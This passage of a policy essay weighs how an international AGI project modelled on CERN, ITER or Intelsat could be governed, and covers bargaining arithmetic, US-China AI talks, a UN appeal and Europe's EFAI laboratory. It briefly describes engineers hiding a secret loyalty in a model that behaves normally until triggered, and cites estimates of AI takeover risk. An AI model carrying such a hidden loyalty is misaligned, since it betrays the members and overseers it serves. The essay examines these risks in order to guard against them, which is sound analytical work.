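CERN is simpler to run. Its 25 member states are contributing 1.23 billion Swiss francs in 2026, according to CERN's budget figures. Each has one vote on the Council, so Germany, which pays 20.4 per cent, has the same say as Estonia, which pays 0.2 per cent. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) lets the Council make most decisions by simple majority, but requires a two-thirds majority for the budget and every member's acceptance for an amendment to the convention.

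Some votes at CERN still depend on how much each member contributes. CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) needed the support of most voting members of the Finance Committee, and those supporters had to account for at least 51 per cent of all contributions. Germany, Britain and France together pay 48.5 per cent, so they could not have blocked the report if everyone else supported it. An AI project could use a similar double majority. If the United States paid for half of the project, it could then block a proposal but could not pass one alone.

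CERN makes its largest decisions slowly. In May 2026 its Council asked the management to prepare a decision on a new collider, and the members hope to decide by 2028 (Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026)). Physicists can wait because the new collider would follow the current one, which will run until the early 2040s. But if AI training becomes six times more efficient each year, rivals could get 36 times as much training from the same chips after two years of discussion. An AI board would therefore have to set its policy in advance and let a director apply it day to day.

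### Secrecy and commercial work

CERN and ITER are poor models for guarding secrets. CERN publishes its results, and its convention lets members withhold any information they consider important to their security. ITER passes technical knowledge to private fusion companies. Neither has had to protect something a member could steal and immediately use against the others.

Intelsat gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data, but American arms-export rules made it hard for the organisation to obtain information from military satellite systems. Armed forces built separate systems for their secret communications. Intelsat could succeed without military technology because civilian satellites were useful without it. An AI project could not separate civilian from military technology so easily. Forethought suggests giving a few founders full technical access and later members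 less. This would reduce the number of possible leaks, but later members would have to trust the founders' account of what the models could do.

Intelsat was also the only one of the three that ran a large commercial service, and it kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. Its owners were usually state agencies or national telephone monopolies, and many of them also decided which foreign satellite companies could operate in their countries. GAO warned that this gave them a financial reason to keep competitors out, and cited a study that found the owners generally charged large markups. Rival companies had to share sensitive business plans with Intelsat to show that they would not do it significant economic harm. Comsat, the American member, denied that Intelsat's privileges necessarily gave it an unfair advantage.

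Governments in an AI project would have the same conflict of interest. They would license AI at home while profiting from the project's models, so they might call a competitor's model unsafe because it was cheaper. Licensing should therefore belong to regulators who do not answer to the ministry that holds the government's stake in the project.

Intelsat eventually lost business to fibre-optic cables and private satellites, and some of its owners thought it made decisions too slowly to adapt. It became a private company in 2001. Competition corrected its faults, but an AI project that could legally forbid competitors would not face the same pressure.

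### Capture by contractors and staff

A board can have fair voting rules and still lose control to whoever does the work. Comsat, a private company, at first both represented the United States in Intelsat and managed the whole system. The other members moved management to Intelsat itself under the 1973 agreement, but the transition lasted until 1979.

An AI board would find it harder than Intelsat to replace its contractor, because only a few companies can train a frontier model, while Intelsat could choose among several satellite manufacturers. After the first contract, the winner's engineers would understand the project's methods and the model's weaknesses better than anyone else. The board could reduce this dependence by hiring two companies from the start and paying each to test the other's work, but this would cost more and give more people access to secrets.

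Staff can also influence a board by deciding which options it sees. CERN's convention forbids its staff to take instructions from any government, which sensibly protects against national favouritism but does not make them neutral about CERN itself. Nikhef notes that CERN has been committed to the proposed collider for years, and CERN's management will now prepare the Council's decision. This is not improper, but the same arrangement would be dangerous if the researchers who wanted to build a more powerful AI also wrote the only report on whether it was safe.

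*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. At each stage of development, this team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Besides ordinary government oversight, the project would have internal auditors and a plan for responding if insiders try to seize power. These are good ideas, but the auditors would need full access to the models and the right to report directly to every member. If they reported only to the director, the people they were auditing could suppress a warning.

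Forethought's draft treaty includes another safeguard, a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person. Auditors would have to test for this, because engineers could hide such a loyalty in a model, which might then behave normally until that country or person needed its help.

### Who would have a say

Most countries would have almost no influence over Intelsat for AGI. If every country outside the founding group were in good standing, one with 100 million people would receive about 0.1 per cent of the equity. A seat on the board requires 1 per cent, so that country would not qualify even if its free equity counted as investment. Forethought admits that the choice of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

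The original Intelsat did more for small members. Its agreement, published by JAXA, let countries combine their shares to qualify for a governor. Groups of at least five countries from the same region could also get a governor, whatever their shares, with a limit of five such governors. Every country also had one vote in a separate assembly. An AI project could copy these arrangements without the United States giving up much power, although a few governors with tiny shares could do more to expose abuses than to prevent them.

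Citizens of the founding countries would have some control through their parliaments, which could ratify the treaty, approve funding and question ministers. ITER shows that this can work. In 2014 Senator Dianne Feinstein threatened to remove the $150 million requested for the American contribution, and pressure from Congress, together with the outside review, pushed ITER into major management reforms. In 2016 the European Parliament's budgetary control committee unanimously refused to recommend approval of the EU's spending on ITER (EU Reporter, *MEPs refuse to sign off on budget for ITER nuclear fusion project*, 2016).

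Parliaments would have less power over an AI project than over ITER. ITER's critics could point to late deliveries and rising costs, but members of parliament might not be allowed to see evidence that a secret model was dangerous. Parliaments would also lose influence if the project no longer needed their money. Intelsat could raise funds from capital markets as well as from its owners, and an organisation that sold AGI to much of the world might be able to fund itself from sales.

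The project's scaling policy would set the safety conditions for building more capable AI. Forethought's draft leaves this policy to a two-thirds vote by the equity holders, but parliaments could approve it instead. Publishing and debating it would not reveal any weights or training methods. Voters can't judge whether a particular training run is safe, but they can reasonably decide how much risk to accept and who should share the gains.

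### Whether the alternatives are less accountable

Defenders of a joint project can reply that the alternatives would give the public even less control. If a company built superintelligence first, a few executives might control it, and foreign governments would have no vote. Even if several companies kept pace with each other, their leaders might all be American and hold similar views. A project run by the US government would answer only to American voters. Britain had no formal say when the US government cut off access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it would have a vote in Intelsat for AGI.

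This is a strong argument against a purely American project, but only if the treaty includes the safeguards in the plan's summary. If the United States had 67.5 per cent of the votes and no founders' rule bound it, Britain's vote could not change the result, and the allies would be little more than investors in an American project.

The comparison with regulated companies is closer. A customer who distrusts one company can use another, and someone harmed by its product can sue. A project with a monopoly would leave customers no alternative, and it might also be immune from lawsuits, as GAO reports Intelsat was because of its treaty status. The project's members could waive that immunity for harm caused by its models and let ordinary courts hear the claims. They would then need a way for judges to see secret evidence without making it public, which some courts already have for national-security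 cases.

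## Would states take part?

Britain's vote in Intelsat for AGI would be useful only if the United States joined and let other members outvote it on some questions. A government deciding whether to join has to compare its share of a joint project with what it could expect from racing to build AGI. A simple calculation shows why the leading country is the hardest to recruit.

### What a leader would want for joining

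Suppose two countries are racing to build a powerful AI that is worth 100 to its owner. The loser gets nothing. A race ends in catastrophe 20 per cent of the time and a joint project 5 per cent of the time, and after a catastrophe nobody gets anything. These numbers are invented to illustrate which beliefs matter to a country deciding whether to join.

If the countries are equally strong, each can expect 40 from racing (0.8 × 0.5 × 100) and 47.5 from an equal share of a joint project (0.95 × 50), so both should join.

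Now suppose one country has an 80 per cent chance of winning. It can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64 from racing but only 47.5 from an equal share, so it should join only if it gets at least 67 per cent of the prize (64/95). The follower would then get the other 33 per cent, worth 31, which is almost twice the 16 it could expect from racing. The follower would do better by racing only if the leader took more than 83 per cent, so both sides gain from any deal that gives the leader between 67 and 83 per cent.

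In general, a country with a probability *p* of winning should ask for a share of at least *p*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *j*), where *r* is the risk of catastrophe in a race and *j* is the risk in a joint project. The table gives this minimum share when *j* is 5 per cent.

| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Country with a 50% chance of winning | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
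| 10% | 47% | 76% | 90% |
| 20% | 42% | 67% | 80% |
| 40% | 32% | 51% | 60% |
| 70% | 16% | 25% | 30% |

A leader that considers a race no more dangerous than a joint project will ask for a share equal to its chance of winning. A leader that thinks a race is much more dangerous will accept much less. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 70 per cent even if the leading company slowed down briefly, while Ryan Greenblatt puts the same risk at about 20 per cent. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would settle for a quarter of the prize if it agreed with Kokotajlo, but would want two-thirds if it agreed with Greenblatt.

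The leader would also want a larger share of the prize if the joint project were riskier. If the risk were 15 per cent, which is Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A, the leader in the original example would want 75 per cent instead of 67.

Overconfidence can prevent a deal. If two equal rivals each believe they have a 60 per cent chance of winning, each will want slightly more than half, and no division can satisfy both. With the original risks, a deal is possible only if the two countries' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than about 119 per cent. The American negotiators of 1946 expected to dominate atomic weapons for decades, so the combined estimates would probably have exceeded this limit even with a less suspicious partner.

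The example assumes that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. If a catastrophe counted as −100 and losing still counted as 0, the leader's minimum share would fall from 67 to about 52 per cent. That happens to be what the United States' share of equity would be in Forethought's Intelsat plan. But equity is easier to divide than military power, and a leader that mainly wants security may not accept money instead.

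### Why members must be able to detect a breach

A fair division is not enough if a member can take its share and keep racing in secret. Suppose two equal partners each expect 47.5 from an honest project. If one of them secretly trains its own model, its chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe returns to 20 per cent. The cheater then expects 72 and its honest partner 8. Without inspection, each partner would do better by cheating, whatever the other did, so both would end up racing.

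If the honest partner discovers the breach early enough to resume the race on equal terms, the cheater can expect only 40. Cheating then leaves the cheater better off on average unless the chance of detection is above 77 per cent. If a cheater who was caught were also penalised by losing chips and trade, leaving it with 20 instead of 40, a 47 per cent chance of detection would be enough to remove that advantage.

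A country also has to trust its partner enough to join. In this example, it should refuse if it thinks there is more than a 19 per cent chance that its partner will cheat without being caught. Katzke and Futerman's case for mutual restraint requires less trust because they assume that a country gains little by racing against a rival that holds back.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI, but they have announced no plans to develop it together or inspect each other's data centres. An earlier meeting in Geneva in May 2024 made little progress. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame mismatched delegations, since the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. They write that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026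 revived interest in talks. The next month, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to a dialogue between their governments.

MacCarthy and Schonander wanted the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of methods, such as ways to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or bioweapons. Each country would adopt precautions because it thought them sensible, not in return for concessions. Their example was from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They wanted to keep chip controls, China's open models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted the talks to aim for limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities.

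The modest version is easier to achieve because each country would take the precautions anyway, so neither needs to inspect the other for cheating. But each government might accept a long slowdown only if the other did too, so exchanging methods could prepare for a slowdown but not bring it about.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The dialogue's next exchange is due by November. The two leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes the intelligence sound fake. The dialogue is therefore about AI in general, not specifically about systems far more capable than humans.

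Some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would have to tell the other. The United States had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security, but even under that standard, officials could disagree about whether the break-in at Hugging Face qualified. The summit produced no major breakthrough, though the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

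Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On his return, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks, so the public evidence for it comes from American officials.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and later of launching a "major military operation". The broader version would cover an AI system's choice of a single target. Under the narrower one, a general could approve an offensive and let an AI system choose the targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could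 come to rely on machine recommendations. A person might then be involved in every decision but only approve what the machine recommended.

Trump went further on 20 November, when he told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win the race. Trump did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

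### American limits on cooperation

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that China was ordering few of them while it built up its own industry. If Chinese companies come to rely on their own chips, the United States will have less to offer in a negotiation and less to withhold if China breaks an agreement. Inspectors will also have to count more chips whose production records China holds.

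Trump has also said that he will not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he means this literally, it rules out two proposed safeguards. Forethought's Intelsat would put half its data centres outside the United States, and "mutually assured compute destruction" would put new American data centres in Mongolia.

The American government has been even clearer in rejecting international regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The United States has also asked the G20 countries not to govern AI, and Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. This opposition makes a worldwide authority very unlikely for now, though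 it does not rule out a bargain with China alone, which Trump seems to prefer. Even an American-led authority would require Washington to accept rules it could not change by itself.

These positions fit a government that is confident of its lead and not very afraid of a race. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Trump describes the technology as "almost completely good". In the calculation above, a country with these beliefs would demand nearly the whole prize.

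But beliefs can change. When he announced the guardrails, Trump said the technology might be "too super". Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A serious incident, or clear evidence that China had caught up, might do more to change American policy than a better draft treaty.

Chinese leaders speak much more favourably about international rules. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collected their statements in a memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In July 2026, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. In 2023, China's foreign ministry supported UN discussions about an institution to govern AI. MIRI selected these statements and wants an international ban, so the memo is not a balanced account of Chinese policy.

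China may sincerely want rules, since the follower in the example gains a great deal from an agreement, but an insincere government could also call for them at little risk while the United States refuses. The Soviet Union's appeals for disarmament in 1946 were weak evidence of sincerity for the same reason. An offer to declare chips or admit inspectors would be much better evidence, but China's published statements contain general promises and no such offer.

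### Appeals at the United Nations

Other governments can't create a worldwide project without the two superpowers, but some have begun to ask for parts of one. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint appeal, published in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, started the initiative. The signatories came from rich and poor countries, including Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

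They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

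The appeal is not binding, and it does not set the thresholds or create an agency. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it at launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds that the leaders did not directly propose slowing AI down. They also did not propose developing it together. Four of the nine countries that Forethought wants as founders of its Intelsat-style project had signed at launch: Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. Their support for common standards may not extend to giving a project a monopoly.

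During the same week, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. These measures would let the three companies keep their own laboratories, so we can infer little from their support about whether they would cooperate with a joint project.

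In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the appeals but wanted countries to act immediately through their own laws. He proposed licences, liability for harm, a halt to self-improving AI, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets. The signatories could do much of this without American permission. A small country that excluded a leading model would lose a useful product and gain little influence over its developer, but the European Union or a group of large countries would have more power. Governments' willingness to use that power would also be a good test of how much they fear the risks they describe.

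### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the nearest thing to a joint project that governments have launched. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland announced it on 2 December 2026, with support from the European Commission. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for private investors and needs too much computing power for universities.

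The first phase is meant to have more than €1 billion in resources. Private partners, including the American chip designer AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million over five years. Their contribution includes computing time and engineering help as well as money. The founders have not revealed how much cash the laboratory will receive, according to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site.

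The seven governments plan to form a consortium that pools public computing power and owns the laboratory. Other countries could join. The laboratory would hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. An advisory committee of researchers and entrepreneurs will help choose the leadership and the first research topics. Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027. The arrangement is much simpler than Intelsat for AGI, but the founders have not yet had to settle who could order the laboratory to stop.

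The governments are studying whether to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour, so the promise is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running all year. If each chip sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, the calculation is:

10⁸ hours × 3,600 seconds × 4×10¹⁴ operations a second ≈ 1.4×10²⁶ operations a year.

Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to a figure that the company's Jared Kaplan published in December. EFAI could therefore train a large model if it spent most of a year's allowance on one run. But it would have to share the allowance among many projects and leave enough for experiments. The governments also haven't decided which machines to use. Some may be slower than the example assumes, and chips spread across separate public computing centres would be less useful for a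 large run than the same number in one building.

The comparison with other investments is less flattering.

| Project or investment | Scale |
|---|---|
| EFAI's first phase | More than €1 billion in resources |
| EFAI's public computing time, if approved | Equivalent to about 11,400 chips |
| One planned European "gigafactory" | 25,000 to 100,000 chips |
| All planned European gigafactories | About €30 billion |
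| Large American technology companies' data centres in 2026 | More than $600 billion |

The gigafactories are large data centres for companies, researchers and public agencies. Based on the planned sizes in Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*, even the smallest could supply all of EFAI's hours more than twice over, so Europe would have room to expand the project if governments gave it priority. If EFAI spread €1 billion evenly over five years, the American companies would be spending well over 2,000 times as much each year, based on the spending figures in The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* (2026). Most of their money pays for services to customers, so this exaggerates the gap in research. But even the whole €1 billion would cover only about a sixth of the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues expect a leading training run to cost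 in 2028.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues that a public-private non-profit can take on risky research that profit-seeking companies avoid. In line with this, EFAI plans to work on simulation, new learning methods, tools for science, and models of the physical world that predict how a scene will change after an action. A small laboratory might make an important discovery in one of these fields without matching American spending on language models.

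The founders' stated aims are research and European sovereignty, not control of dangerous AI. They want to keep talented researchers in Europe, create new companies and depend less on American and Chinese technology. At the end of the Paris conference where they launched EFAI, President Emmanuel Macron said of the wider European effort that "we want to win this race" (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). Companies at the conference presented around 30 projects of their own, worth more than €3 billion. EFAI would add to the competition that a joint project with a monopoly would try to replace.

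Sovereignty will also be hard to achieve with American chips. AMD is one of EFAI's founding partners, and a Commission official admitted that American suppliers such as Nvidia are "omnipresent" in European plans. The American government could restrict future chips much as it restricted Anthropic's models in June. European governments could use the Dutch company ASML, which makes essential chip-making machines, as leverage, but that would turn a research project into a trade dispute.

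EFAI's commitment to open science makes a promise of peaceful use harder to enforce. A model that predicts how objects move could help control a factory robot or a military drone. The founders have not decided how to license the laboratory's results, or whether to give up control of its models by publishing the weights.

The initiative shows that democracies will pool resources for AI when each has little chance of leading alone. The plan also leaves room for the seven founders' own companies and national programmes. The United States would give up much more by joining a project that limited its development. Finland, Germany and the Netherlands support both EFAI and the UN appeal, but they have not offered to put EFAI under international inspection. They could make that offer without waiting for the United States or China, and inspection would be relatively safe to try at a small laboratory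 with few military secrets.
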